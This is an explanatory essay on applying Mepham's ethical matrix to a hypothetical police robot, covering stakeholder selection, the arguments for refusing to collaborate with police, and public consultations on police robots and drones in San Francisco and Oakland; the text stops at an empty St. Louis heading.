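# Building an ethical matrix for a police robot: who is consulted and how their positions become rules

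## What is an ethical matrix, and what would one for a police robot have to settle?

An ethical matrix is a table for thinking through the ethics of a technology. Each row stands for a group that the technology affects, each column for a value at stake, and each cell records what respecting that value requires for that group. Ben Mepham, of the Centre for Applied Bioethics at the University of Nottingham, introduced the tool in 1994 for decisions about food and farming, such as whether to license a genetically engineered hormone for dairy cows. *Ethical Matrix Manual* (Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006) describes the intended users as people who know the technology, or care about it, but have little or no training in ethical theory.

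Researchers have since applied the matrix to artificial intelligence. *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) makes it one step in designing a new system, and *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating the harms of AI, also draws on it. A police force that sends robots to emergency calls faces the kind of decision the matrix was designed for, because several groups want different things from the same machine. No force or research group appears to have published a matrix based on a real consultation about a police robot, so any worked example has to be hypothetical.

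### Mepham's table

The standard columns, or dimensions, are respect for wellbeing, autonomy and fairness. Wellbeing represents utilitarianism, the tradition in moral philosophy that judges an action by how much good it produces. Autonomy represents the duty-based ethics of Immanuel Kant, who held that people are ends in themselves. Fairness represents John Rawls's account of justice.

The idea of turning rival theories into a short list of principles comes from medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, two American ethicists, wanted to help doctors and nurses with everyday problems. They treated their principles as prima facie, meaning that each holds unless a claim under another principle outweighs it in the case at hand. Users therefore don't have to decide first whether Kant or the utilitarians were right. The Food Ethics Council's *Ethical Matrix*, a summary of the method by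 a body to which Mepham belonged, calls the matrix's three principles a lowest common denominator and treats them as a starting point for discussion.

Each row of the matrix represents what Mepham called an interest group. Most later writers say stakeholders, meaning people or groups that affect the technology's use or are affected by it. Mepham includes a group only if it has ethical standing, meaning that it matters for its own sake, so dairy cows and wildlife can have rows alongside farmers and shoppers. Four rows have usually been enough.

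The dairy hormone, bovine somatotrophin, shows what goes into the cells. Farmers who inject it every two weeks can expect 12 to 15 per cent more milk on average. The extra strain on the cow may make her ill more often, and her milk contains more of a growth factor that some scientists suspect of being a risk to people who drink it. The row for consumers, condensed from the manual, looks like this:

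| Consumers | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the principle requires | Safe, acceptable food and a good quality of life | Democratic, informed choice, for example of food | A supply of affordable food |
| Evidence about the hormone | Experts reporting to the EU suggested possible, poorly defined risks; an international committee denied any significant risk | Most American milk carries no label, so buyers cannot avoid milk from treated cows | No clear evidence of an effect on milk prices |

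The upper line sets a standard, and the lower line describes how well the technology meets it. Some users add a score, commonly from −2 for a principle strongly infringed to +2 for one strongly respected. A genetically modified crop might score +1 for farmers' profits and −1 for biodiversity. A cell entry can therefore be a requirement, an expected effect or a number, and anyone reading someone else's matrix needs to know which it is.

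The hormone case also shows that the matrix can locate a disagreement but cannot settle it. The United States licensed the hormone in 1994, and the European Union extended a moratorium on it indefinitely in 1999. Mepham and colleagues reconstruct an ethical case for each decision from the same twelve cells. Supporters of the licence would stress the farmer's freedom to innovate and the economic gains, and would regard the cows' extra illness as treatable. Supporters of the ban would point to pain and disease in the herd and to the unresolved question about human health. The two sides disagree partly over the facts and partly over how much each cell should count.

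Adding up the scores would not help, and the manual calls it "a serious misuse" of the tool, because the numbers are rough shorthand and the cells do not carry equal weight. Even within a single cell, a plus may not cancel a minus, since many people think the duty not to harm an animal is stronger than the duty to improve its life. The matrix also usually compares only two situations, often the present one and the one the technology would bring. Even if everyone agreed on the weights, the better of the two may still be much worse than a third option that nobody proposed.

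For these reasons the Food Ethics Council describes the matrix as an aid to rational thought and democratic deliberation, not a substitute for them. The limitations that participants in Mepham's workshops listed anonymously included the question "how do we get to a decision point?" A government committee can leave that question open for a while, or write a report recording the disagreement. But a robot in the street has to act within seconds, and whatever it does will favour some cells of the matrix over others.

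### Which decisions police robots make in 2026

Much of the equipment that police call robots makes few decisions on its own. *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises a study by the EU's police agency that lists restricted autonomy, short battery life and specialisation in single tasks among the main limits of current systems.

Bomb-disposal and reconnaissance robots fit that description. Spot, a 75-pound four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, works with more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada, according to company data in The Star's *A US$100,000 robot dog is becoming standard in policing* (2025). Police send it into armed standoffs, hostage rescues and incidents with hazardous materials. The bomb squad in Portland, Oregon, has one that can climb stairs or open a door on a single command and has limited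 collision avoidance. An officer drives it by remote control and decides whether it should climb the stairs, though the robot controls its own movements as it climbs. The City of Portland states that artificial intelligence does not operate it. Boston Dynamics gives a similar account of a sheriff's bomb squad in Pennsylvania, whose operators watch live video and steer from a handheld tablet.

Drones that fly to emergency calls automate more of the work. The drone waits on a rooftop, takes off when a call comes in and streams video to the officers on their way. Chula Vista, California, started in 2018 and has flown more than 25,000 missions, with drones arriving in about 97 seconds, Fernández reports in *Called 911?*. The practice is still spreading. Tucson's one-year pilot sends autonomous drones to fires, serious crashes and water rescues, and the city expects them to arrive within two to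 three minutes, according to Cree (2026), in *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls*. Phoenix has launched a similar program, according to O'Kelley (2026), in *Phoenix police and fire departments launch drone-first-responder program to arrive at scenes*.

How much the pilot does varies from city to city. New York's police drones fly autonomously to selected priority calls, such as robberies and searches for missing people. In Fresno, California, pilots work mainly from headquarters, but the drones can also fly themselves and lock on to a vehicle. Fenley reports in *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit* that on 148 of the Fresno programme's first 275 calls, the pilot identified a person or vehicle of interest before ground units arrived, and that about a fifth of the calls closed without any officer attending. Dallas pilots can lower the level of response or mark a call as resolved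 based on what they see, the Dallas Observer reports in *DPD debuts ‘de-escalating’ drone first responder, aims to shorten response times*. In both Fresno and Dallas, software may fly the drone, but a person interprets the video and decides how the police respond.

Street robots in China have taken over a little of that interpreting. Since May 2026, SUPCON has placed 15 wheeled traffic robots at junctions in Hangzhou. From 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. they move between pre-set positions without remote control, pick out riders without helmets or pedestrians crossing against the signal, and warn them aloud. Traffic police monitor and dispatch the robots from a central platform. SUPCON claims more than 95 per cent accuracy in recognising violations and over 170,000 warnings, but Reuters could not verify these figures, according to its report carried by AsiaOne as *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus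 the arrest powers* (2026). A later upgrade lets the robots turn to face the traffic as conditions change, according to LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026). The robots have no weapon and no power of arrest, and enforcement stays with human officers, according to Popa's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026). However, the software chooses which passer-by to address without an officer approving the choice first.

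NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026) relays claims that a new "robotic police station" in the Bantian area has humanoids, robot dogs and patrol vehicles that patrol by themselves, detect suspicious behaviour and respond to emergencies. These claims come partly from social media and state media, and they don't make clear how much a human operator does.

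Humanoids elsewhere are at an early stage. One patrolled preset routes and gave traffic warnings at the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November, according to Zhang's state newspaper report, *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (2026). Singapore wants humanoids to help with dangerous police work and prison tasks by 2028, according to CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026). In the United States they remain mostly a proposal. In *Humanoids in uniform*, police lieutenant Singh suggests using them for non-critical incidents over the next decade and concedes that nobody has settled who would be liable if one injured someone.

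### A robot arrives first and a person walks away

Suppose an unarmed ground robot reaches an emergency call before any officer, and a person at the scene walks away from it. The robot can follow, hold its position and keep watching, or withdraw. Its recordings do not yet show whether the person is a suspect, a victim, a witness or a neighbour who came out to look.

The case is invented, but each option has a rough counterpart in service. Drones in Sterling Heights, Michigan, already help police locate fleeing suspects, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). Most first-responder drones are meant to hold position and watch, and a Dallas drone pilot who marks a call as resolved has in effect decided to withdraw. Robots may soon pursue suspects on the ground too. The News International's *AI-powered police robots to fight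 crime by 2028* reports that Ivan Sun, a professor at the University of Delaware, expects police robots to move beyond bomb disposal and chase suspects over long distances without tiring.

If the robot follows the person, the police learn only where that person went. The robot in this example is unarmed and, like the police drone described by a defence lawyer whom Fernández quotes, it "cannot make an arrest, secure a scene, or put hands on a patient". Following also burdens someone who may have done nothing, who will probably notice the machine behind them and who may take it for an order to stop. Anyone still at the scene is worse off too, because the robot's camera has left. If the robot holds its position instead, the officers may lose a suspect, and if it withdraws, they arrive knowing little more than the caller told them.

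A matrix for this robot would have to show those drawbacks for each group and then support a choice among the options. It also needs a fourth option, which is to send no robot and wait for the officers. Otherwise a force could establish that holding position is better than following and never learn that residents would have preferred no robot at all. Some entries require facts that may be hard to find, such as how often a person who leaves a scene turns out to matter to the case. The law will also rule out some conduct before anyone is consulted.

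What the robot ought to do does not depend on whether an operator or the software picks the option. Who picks matters later, when somebody has to turn the answer into a limit that binds whichever one is choosing.

### From a preference to a constraint

An ethical matrix for a police robot requires people's normative preferences, which are their views about what the robot ought to do. For example, a woman who lives on the street where the robot works may want it to stay away from her house because the motor wakes her child. She may also think a police robot ought not to follow people whom nobody has accused of anything, even on a street she never visits. Only the second preference is normative, because the first is about what suits her.

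At a public meeting she says that the robot should let people leave unless the caller has reported a weapon or an injury, because most of them will have done nothing wrong. With a reason and a condition attached, her view has become a position that other people can examine. Elicitation, the work of getting people to state their positions, can be done through a public meeting like this one, a survey or a workshop of the kind the manual describes.

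Someone then has to write a cell entry. In the row for people at the scene, under autonomy, the entry might be a requirement ("free to leave without a robot following"), an expected effect ("witnesses stop coming forward") or a score of −2 for the option to follow. All three are much shorter than what she said and leave out her exception for weapons and injuries.

A British workshop on AI in policing shows how easily that happens. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to rate 13 uses of AI, none of them a robot, as green, amber or red. All three groups that returned a sheet on live facial recognition chose amber, meaning that police should deploy it only in a specific context and with rigorous checks. The researchers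 converted these ratings to numbers, recorded in the summary as 3, 3, 3. Groups that wanted different contexts and checks would have produced the same numbers. The sheets also had space for the conditions, and the researchers analysed those answers, but anyone who used only the numbers would lose them.

The last step is a constraint, a limit on the robot's conduct that a police force imposes through policy, hardware or software. The force could forbid operators to send the robot after a departing person unless the dispatcher has logged a weapon or an injury, cap the robot's speed below walking pace, or program it to stop 20 metres from the address. The written policy keeps the woman's exception but works only if operators obey it. The speed cap is harder to evade, but it removes the exception, because the robot would be just as slow when following a man with a knife. None of the three settles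 whether a robot that stands still and tracks someone down the street with a zoom lens is following them.

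## Who should have a row in the matrix?

The woman at the public meeting has a clear claim to a row in the matrix because the robot works on her street. The engineer who wrote its navigation software, the police chief who ordered it and a professor who studies how people react to machines could also tell the meeting something useful, but it is less clear whether each of them should have a row.

*AI Sustainability in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, defines stakeholders broadly, as anyone who may be affected by a decision, has the authority to influence it, or is especially vulnerable to it because of some characteristic, such as a disability. People who organise consultations often count expertise as another reason to include someone.

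An ethical matrix should have rows for the people whom the robot affects or puts at risk, because they have interests to record in the cells. A passer-by whom the robot films has an interest in privacy even if nothing goes wrong. A man whom officers might mistake for a suspect because the video is blurred also qualifies, even if that never happens. Authority and expertise are good reasons to consult someone, but they don't justify a row. A professor consulted for her expertise loses nothing if the robot follows a stranger, so she would have no interests to record.

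Leslie and colleagues also ask teams to assess each group's salience, which is roughly how much attention its claims deserve. Groups with more influence over the project are rated as more salient. This is sensible for managing a project, since a powerful group that nobody consulted can stop it. In an ethical matrix, however, it would favour the police chief, who can make himself heard anyway, over a teenager who can't make herself heard.

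One useful way to check the list is with value-sensitive design, an approach to building technology that the American computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing in the 1990s. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or use its output, from indirect stakeholders, who do neither but are still affected. The officer who steers the robot and the officer who watches its video are both direct stakeholders. A neighbour whose kitchen appears in the background of the video is an indirect one. The person walking away is harder to classify, because she interacts with the robot without having chosen to. Designers tend to study the people who use their products, so the distinction prompts them to look for others who are affected. The distinction does not measure how much anyone has at stake, and people who never operate the robot may have the most to lose.

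### Four rows for the emergency call

Applied to the robot that arrives before the officers, these tests produce four rows. The contents here are hypothetical.

| Row | How the robot affects them | Risk they bear | Authority over the robot | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who are stopped or suspected | It films them and may follow them | Wrongful suspicion, or force from officers who arrive expecting a suspect | None | Why innocent people walk away from police |
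| Residents and bystanders | It films their homes and uses their pavement | Lost privacy, or danger if a violent person escapes | Indirect, through elections and public meetings | Who uses the street, and when |
| Officers | They see the scene before they reach it | Injury, or blame for acting on a misleading picture | They operate it, under orders | How such calls usually unfold |
| Callers and victims | A machine reaches them before a person does | Further harm if the robot leaves, or retaliation if it exposes them | They can start the response but not direct it | What happened before the robot came |

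Each row describes a role, and one person can have several roles in the same evening. The first row covers anyone the police treat as a suspect, whatever that person has done. A victim who leaves because she is frightened can look like a suspect to the police, so she belongs in the first row as well as the last.

The manufacturer and the oversight bodies have no row, but they should still be consulted. Without the manufacturer's advice, a police force might promise residents that the robot will stay 20 metres from their doors, then discover that its sensors cannot judge that distance in heavy rain. Members of a civilian complaints board know what people have complained about before, and would probably ask how anyone could find out afterwards what the robot did.

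The robot directly affects children and people in a mental-health crisis. They already fall somewhere in the four rows, but a general entry may be wrong for them. One such entry is "free to leave without a robot following". If the caller has said that the person is suicidal, following at a distance might save a life, though a machine with flashing lights might also make the crisis worse. A child may run from the robot because it is frightening. Leslie and colleagues would have a team look for such cases early by checking the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, including age and disability, and then any other circumstance that makes someone vulnerable. A separate line within a row is often enough to record the difference. If that line differs from the rest of the row in most columns, the group probably needs its own row.

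### Heavily policed communities

The table above puts people who see police on their street every day in the same row as people who hardly ever see them. Robots are unlikely to affect the two groups equally. The American roboticists Williams and Haring complain in their 2023 paper *No Justice, No Robots* that facial recognition is used in low-income and minority neighbourhoods but not in white ones. If a force sends its robot mostly to one district, most of the robot's mistakes will affect people there, and an entry that averages the whole city hides those mistakes.

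A row for heavily policed communities has drawbacks. Their members already appear in other rows, as residents, callers and suspects and sometimes as officers. They also disagree with one another. A shopkeeper who has been robbed twice may welcome a robot that his teenage son fears. Somebody has to define the community, and if the police do so from their own arrest figures, they will tend to pick the streets they already patrol most. An extra row can also change the result if anyone later adds up the entries.

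One way to decide whether a heavily policed district needs its own row is to write the entries twice, once for that district and once for the rest of the city. Residents of a quiet suburb might ask for a sign that shows when the camera is on, while those in the heavily policed district might ask the force to send the robot only when someone is in danger. These requests call for different limits on the robot, so the two groups need separate rows. If both groups asked for the sign, one row would be enough, and the fairness column could record where the robot spends its time.

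### People who cannot or will not attend

The dairy cows in Mepham's example could not speak for themselves, so someone else had to write their row. A small child, or a person in the middle of a psychotic episode, also needs someone to speak for them. Other people could attend a workshop but stay away. Williams and Haring point out that people whom police have assaulted are reluctant to report it to the police, and that some of them risk arrest or deportation if they speak out. A workshop in a police station will miss many of the people who know most about being stopped, and the organisers may mistake their absence for a lack of interest.

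The available proxies all have blind spots. A public defender has seen hundreds of arrests but seldom meets the people police stopped and let go. A former psychiatric patient knows what a crisis feels like, but perhaps not the kind that brings the police. Parents can speak for their children, but a parent whose son has run away may want the robot to follow him no matter what, even though he may have had a reason to run.

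Researchers, too, may not reliably represent the people affected. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, a 2024 paper on robots that use language models, the researchers admit that they might misunderstand or co-opt the views of communities they mean to support. They all work in computing and technical fields and have spent most of their adult lives in the Global North. Leslie and colleagues want every project team to examine itself in this way through "positionality reflection", in which members consider how their background, education and place in the organisation shape their ability to identify and understand the people affected. This may make a team more careful, but it does not bring anyone else into the consultation.

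Organisers can limit the damage by holding some meetings without police and labelling entries written by proxies. If a label shows that a public defender wrote a cell from her case files, members of the group she wrote for can correct it later. Where nobody knows enough to speak for a group, an empty cell is better than a guess because readers can see that something is missing.

### The manufacturer and the police command

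The manufacturer and the police command both have authority over the robot, and Leslie and colleagues tell teams to consider organisations as well as affected communities when they list stakeholders. But teams use the matrix to judge these two organisations' decisions, which is a reason not to give them rows. Mepham's table had a row for the farmers who used the hormone but none for the company that sold it.

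A company selling the robot has an interest in the outcome because it may lose a sale. Giving that interest a row would put the lost sale in the same table as the freedom of the person walking away, and a reader might be tempted to trade one against the other. The police command has a stronger case for inclusion because it has a duty to protect the public. But it owes that duty to callers and residents, so the duty can already be covered in their rows. The residents' row can also cover the robot's cost, since residents pay for it as taxpayers.

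Neither organisation should therefore have a row for this robot. The organisers still need both organisations to answer factual questions, such as how far the camera can see or how many officers are on duty at night. If the chief objects that a proposed limit is unworkable, the other participants can ask for evidence instead of treating the objection as one more interest to balance. Ordinary officers keep their row because they can get hurt and do not set the policy, but they should write that row themselves rather than have the chief do it.

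### The case for refusing to help

Williams and Haring think roboticists should not take part in building the matrix. They led a campaign whose signatories publicly refused to do research with or for law enforcement. In their paper "No Justice, No Robots", which shares the campaign's name, they argue more fully for the same refusal, focusing on American police.

Williams and Haring begin with trust. Working with someone makes a researcher vulnerable, because the partner may use the work in ways she never intended. Following the philosopher David Danks, they hold that trust is well grounded only when there are good reasons to believe that the partner is disposed to behave suitably. They argue that a researcher has no rational basis for collaborating if she has evidence that the partner's dispositions are bad, or simply lacks evidence that they are good.

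Working with the police on a robot can go wrong in three ways. The police may misuse the robot. The collaboration may make the police look more respectable than they deserve, whatever the robot does, as Jeffrey Epstein used his donations to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to launder his reputation. And students from communities that police have mistreated may avoid the laboratory, or robotics altogether, leaving fewer people in the field who would recognise a harmful design. The researcher has to consider each danger for the individual officer, the department and policing as an institution.

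Williams and Haring chose a sympathetic test case. Rita, a roboticist, is thinking of developing a bomb-disposal robot with Anton, a police lieutenant. They cite a 2018 case in which police in Maine used a robot to bomb the home of a mentally ill resident. Anton may be entirely honest, but Rita cannot be sure that his colleagues, or another department that acquires her design, would never do the same. Even if they never do, her work still suggests to the public that the police are the right people to receive the money and the technology.

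Williams and Haring trace policing in the American South to slave patrols and in the Southwest to the Texas Rangers' violence against Native and Mexican residents. They argue that the war on drugs continued the pattern, because federal grants rewarded departments for drug arrests. They doubt that reform can change this. When New York reduced marijuana possession to a minor violation, police increased arrests through stop-and-frisk. They also issued summonses that forced poor people to choose between missing work and facing charges for not appearing in court. According to an advocacy group, only 5 per cent of civilian complaints against the police in Los Angeles succeeded, and none of those alleging discrimination did.

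If they are right, the main question is whether anyone should have helped the police to get a robot, and anyone who builds a matrix to decide whether the robot should follow, hold its position or withdraw has already assumed that the answer is yes. They propose "abolitionist robotics", in which roboticists would campaign to replace the police with other services and would work with those services instead on useful projects, including bomb disposal.

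Williams (2024) has since tried to describe more exactly what roboticists control, using a method he calls Matrix-Guided Technology Power Analysis. The name refers to the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's "matrix of domination", a theory of how systems of power are organised and experienced, rather than to a table to fill in. *Examine Power* divides this matrix into structural, disciplinary, hegemonic and interpersonal domains. Zhu, Lucena and colleagues explain in *From Actuators to Action* (2026) that the theory covers oppression by race, class and gender together, while robotics usually considers a narrower range of power.

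Interpersonal power operates in everyday encounters, as when a robot tells someone to stop and she obeys. Williams told the podcast AI for All Tomorrows in 2025 that roboticists interested in social power had studied this kind almost exclusively. Cultural power, his name for the hegemonic domain, operates through norms and stereotypes. His example is a classroom robot in South Korea that displayed a white woman's face while women in the Philippines operated it out of sight. Disciplinary power operates through rules and surveillance, and a designer exercises it when she decides what the software will treat as suspicious. Structural power operates through laws and institutions, and Williams's example is the decision whether to work with the police. *Degrees of Freedom Update 3* (Williams, 2025) puts police robots in this domain.

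The analysis also covers what a technology is likely to do by default, given the history around it, and what else it could do. For the emergency call, the ethical matrix can record the effects of an order to stop or of a bad rule for spotting suspects, because those effects fall on particular people in the rows. The decision to supply the robot made those effects possible, but it came earlier, so a matrix that begins with the robot already at the scene has no cell for it.

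Much of the case for refusal depends on treating American policing as a single institution, because then a well-run department cannot earn trust through its own record. Someone who sees thousands of separate agencies will want evidence about the one asking for help. Williams and Haring also let missing data count against the police, which is reasonable when a department hides its figures but harsh when it never had the staff to collect them. The Los Angeles figures show that few complaints succeed, but they don't show how many should have succeeded.

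Refusal may also achieve less than they hope. They argue that police can hardly acquire specialised robots, apart from cheap drones, without roboticists' cooperation. But they also report that the Pentagon had passed 700 surplus robots to police by 2016, and a professor who refuses does not stop a company from selling. Their point about respectability still holds, because Rita can decline to lend her name to the police even if the police get a robot anyway.

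### Is "do not deploy" a real option?

Supporters of the matrix can reply that it need not assume deployment, because "do not deploy" can be one of the options under assessment. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* supports this approach, recommending that pausing, reworking or winding down a system remain legitimate choices alongside continuing it. This is partly to prevent false inclusion, in which people take part but cannot change anything.

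However, not sending a robot to one call is a much smaller decision than not having one. Under the fourth option in the running example, waiting for the officers, the police still have the robot and can send it to the next call. To take seriously the option of refusing to have a robot at all, the organisers would have to assess the whole programme, including what else the money could buy.

The people building the matrix would also have to decide who would respond if the robot were not sent. If the only alternative is armed officers, the robot may seem the better option for a person in a mental-health crisis. It might seem worse than a team of mental-health workers, which is closer to what Williams and Haring want. *An Abolitionist Horizon for (Police) Reform* describes demands to reduce the scale and scope of policing, and it treats reform as one essential strategy for doing so. By that standard,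 rejecting the robot achieves little if the police keep the money budgeted for it.

The option must also be one that somebody can choose. If a force signs a five-year contract before the first workshop, residents can only comment on a purchase that has already been made. The consultation would have to come before the contract, and a body outside the force, such as the city council, would need the power to refuse the purchase. It would help if that body published beforehand what findings would lead it to refuse, because otherwise it can respond to any objection by adding another safeguard.

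Design Museum Foundation's *Abolish the Cop Inside Your (Designer’s) Head* accuses police of using design methods to appear changed while their basic structure stays the same. A carefully run matrix could serve that purpose whichever option the force chooses, because even dropping the robot after a consultation would make the force appear to listen. Williams and Haring do want researchers who work with police to show that the affected communities approved the project and helped to design it. A matrix could supply some of that evidence, though Williams and Haring add that such evidence would not remove all the risks.

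The reply therefore works better for a city council than for Rita. A council deciding whether to pay for the robot will decide badly if it never hears from the people the robot would follow. But Rita has to decide whether to help before the first workshop, because helping the police draft the matrix is already collaborating with them.

Some residents may refuse to take part for the same reasons. If a neighbourhood group boycotts the workshop because it wants no police robots, the organisers can record the boycott and the group's reasons under the "no robot" option. They should not look for a friendlier group to fill in its cells. The group may object even to having its boycott recorded, since that makes the consultation look more complete than it was.

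## Who has been consulted about police robots, and what did it change?

Most consultation about police robots happens at public hearings, where residents comment on a policy that the police have already drafted. News reports and official records usually show who objected and how the vote went, but not why a limit was added to the policy. The best evidence that participants were responsible for a limit is an early draft without it, a request for it, and a later draft that includes it. Even then, something else, such as a lawsuit, may have caused the change. San Francisco has twice come close to providing this evidence, first for ground robots and then for drones.

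### San Francisco's vote on robots that kill

In 2022 the San Francisco police had a dozen working ground robots, which they used to inspect bombs and places where officers could not see well. They had never used one to deliver an explosive, but they wanted permission to do so against a violent or armed suspect when lives were at stake, as Dallas police had done in 2016 to kill a sniper who had killed five officers. On 29 November the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved the policy by 8 votes to 3, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco supervisors vote to allow police to deploy robots that kill*.

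Civil-liberties and police-oversight groups had objected that the policy would further militarise a force already too aggressive with poor and minority residents. The day before the vote, the city's Public Defender, whose office represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, asked the supervisors to restore a line barring police from using robots to apply force to anyone. The supervisors attached conditions instead. Officers would first have to try other tactics or conclude that these would fail, and only a few senior officers could authorise using a robot to kill.

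City legislation needs a second vote, which is normally a formality. But a week later, a majority voted to ban lethal force by police robots and sent the original proposal back for revision, according to the Dutch technology site Tweakers. Supervisor Dean Preston, who had led the opposition, said the people of San Francisco had "spoken loud and clear". His press release, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, describes widespread condemnation of the first vote.

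Public anger is the most plausible explanation for so quick a reversal, even though Preston had an obvious reason to credit the public with his victory. Neither account of the second vote mentions new evidence about the robots. Some of the anger came from people abroad who would never meet the robot and would have no row in the matrix. The supervisors also gave the Public Defender less than he had asked for. A robot that knocked a man down without killing him would break the Public Defender's proposed rule but not the ban on lethal force.

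### California's Assembly Bill 481

The supervisors were voting because Assembly Bill 481, a California law signed in September 2021, requires police to get local approval for listed "military equipment". That category covers remotely piloted drones and San Francisco's ground robots, though none of those robots came from military surplus.

The San Francisco Public Defender's Office explains in *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026) that the police must write a policy stating what each type of equipment is for and how they may use it. The local governing body, usually a city council, must approve that policy by ordinance. The police need approval again before using the same equipment for a new purpose or in a new way. The law also requires an annual report and a community meeting.

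Residents therefore see detailed information. The San Francisco Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Proposed Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy*, for example, lists the cost of the department's first drones and accessories ($35,053.91) and the training that pilots need. But the procedure does not require a council to adopt what residents ask for. California also has no comprehensive statute on police use of drones, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state*, so many of the limits depend on each city's own rules.

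The annual report may even loosen a limit. San Francisco's police reported about 1,122 drone deployments in 2025, including patrols, which were not among the uses the supervisors approved in 2024. In 2026 the supervisors accepted the report and authorised continued use of the equipment "as described" in it. The Public Defender argues that this authorisation was invalid because the supervisors passed a resolution when the law requires an ordinance, and because they cannot approve a new use after the fact. If the argument fails, police in other cities could also exceed a limit for a year and then ask the council to approve what they did.

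### Oakland's town hall

Oakland's police dropped a proposal similar to San Francisco's after a public backlash in 2022. Their 2026 consultation attracted much less attention. The legally required annual meeting in June drew a small audience, according to *OPD wants to expand drone use* (Khalid, 2026). Officials reported 170 drone deployments in 2025, up from 145 the year before, and no complaints about military equipment. They also said they wanted drones to reach emergency calls before officers.

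By early November, the plan was to station six drones on rooftops at three sites. Officers at headquarters could launch them as soon as a call came in. A research director at Oakland Privacy, a local non-profit, asked who would oversee the flights if not the police themselves. The police chief promised to disclose every flight and its purpose. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission approved the programme, but the council had not yet voted, according to CBS News' *New proposal could see drones arriving before police during Oakland emergencies*.

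Neither report identifies a limit that changed because of the town hall. The chief's promise responds to a real concern, but it will bind his successor only if it becomes part of the policy. He also said that such programmes had been "proven to reduce uses of force". CalMatters reports that a February 2026 study from the University of California, Berkeley, found no evidence that first-responder drones reduce police shootings or the overall use of force, though they can shorten response times. Residents who relied on the chief's claim might therefore have accepted drones for a benefit that the study did not find.

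### San Francisco's drone order

San Francisco's new drone policy, Department General Order 10.12, is much better documented. It follows Proposition E, a ballot measure that 54 per cent of voters approved in March 2024. The measure directs police to use drones as much as possible to fight crime, subject to the city's protections for privacy and civil liberties.

The San Francisco Police Department took public comments on a draft of DGO 10.12 from 3 March to 15 April 2026. *DGO 10.12 Public Comment Joint Responses* (2026) lists 15 entries and the department's reply to each. The department adopted nine of them in some form, nearly all about wording or layout, such as a request to write "Department" instead of "SFPD". A more substantive one led the department to make clear that a ban on monitoring people because of race, gender, religion or sexual orientation also covers other legally protected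 groups.

Another entry came from a resident who found a drone launch pad on a fire-station roof, outside the window where they got dressed. The resident suggested keeping launch pads away from homes, perhaps by 100 feet. The department treated this as a question rather than a recommendation and replied that living "next to an active fire station will come with noise disturbances". It cited existing privacy rules but did not say whether a pad should be outside someone's window.

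The Department of Police Accountability, the city's oversight agency, had little more influence. The police declined to include any of its nine recommendations in the order, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *DGO 10.12 DPA Rec Grid and SFPD Responses*. They agreed to act on one, a request for audit criteria, but said those details belonged in a separate internal order. The agency wanted guidance on zoom lenses and on drones at protests. It also asked for a meeting at every district station and a working group to turn residents' views into policy. The police replied that the public would have other chances to comment and that the vote for Proposition E showed strong support. But someone who voted for police drones may still not want one to film their garden, and the agency was asking about limits of that kind.

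Proposition E calls for community engagement before the Police Commission, the civilian body that sets police policy, considers a change. The police chief may waive it, and did so on 30 June. Lew (2026) justified the waiver in *DGO 10.12* by citing the feedback already received, the need for immediate action and the clarity the changes would offer, but he did not explain why the matter was urgent.

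Under the June draft, the San Francisco Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), officers could fly drones "in any situation in which a member may be deployed", apart from a short list of prohibited uses. Drone operators could also close a call without any officer attending. The prohibited uses included drones as "a force option", but that ban did not come from the spring comments, since it was already in the version the department published for comment in February.

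On 1 September the Public Defender, the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California and 13 other organisations asked the commission to reject the draft. They objected mainly to patrols. They argued that when a drone answers a call, the call limits where the drone should go, what officers look for and when the flight ends, but that on a patrol flight officers can watch everyone first and look for a reason to investigate afterwards. They named five Californian police departments, including Chula Vista's, that run drone programmes but rule out patrol or random surveillance flights. They also cited a report that an unprotected link had left live police drone video open to outsiders for about six months.

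The commission held back its approval. Its president told the police to answer the groups' concerns by 30 September, according to 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026). On 14 October, after hours of comment, the commission approved a revised order by 5 votes to 1. Solinsky Duryea (2026) reports in *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* that the order bars "general surveillance" and requires a warrant when officers use a drone specifically to look inside a home or an enclosed private yard. But CalMatters reports that the commissioners advanced the policy "without adding a warrant mandate". Both reports may be right if speakers wanted warrants for more kinds of flight than the order requires.

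The ban on general surveillance is the clearest case of a limit that followed a request. It was missing in June, the September letter asked for a restriction of this kind, and it was there in October. The origin of the warrant rule is less clear. The letter cited a California Supreme Court ruling against police who had inspected an enclosed backyard from the air without a warrant, but the city's lawyers may have wanted the rule anyway, because Sonoma County had settled a lawsuit in September over hundreds of warrantless drone searches.

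The groups did not get their working group, and officers may still fly drones for "public safety", which could cover much of what the letter called patrol. The order also needs the supervisors' approval. Bultman (2026) reports in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns* that the policy was still in development in mid-November and that some data in the flight records was vague or missing. Without good records, an outsider would struggle to find out whether a flight had been general surveillance.

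### St. Louis

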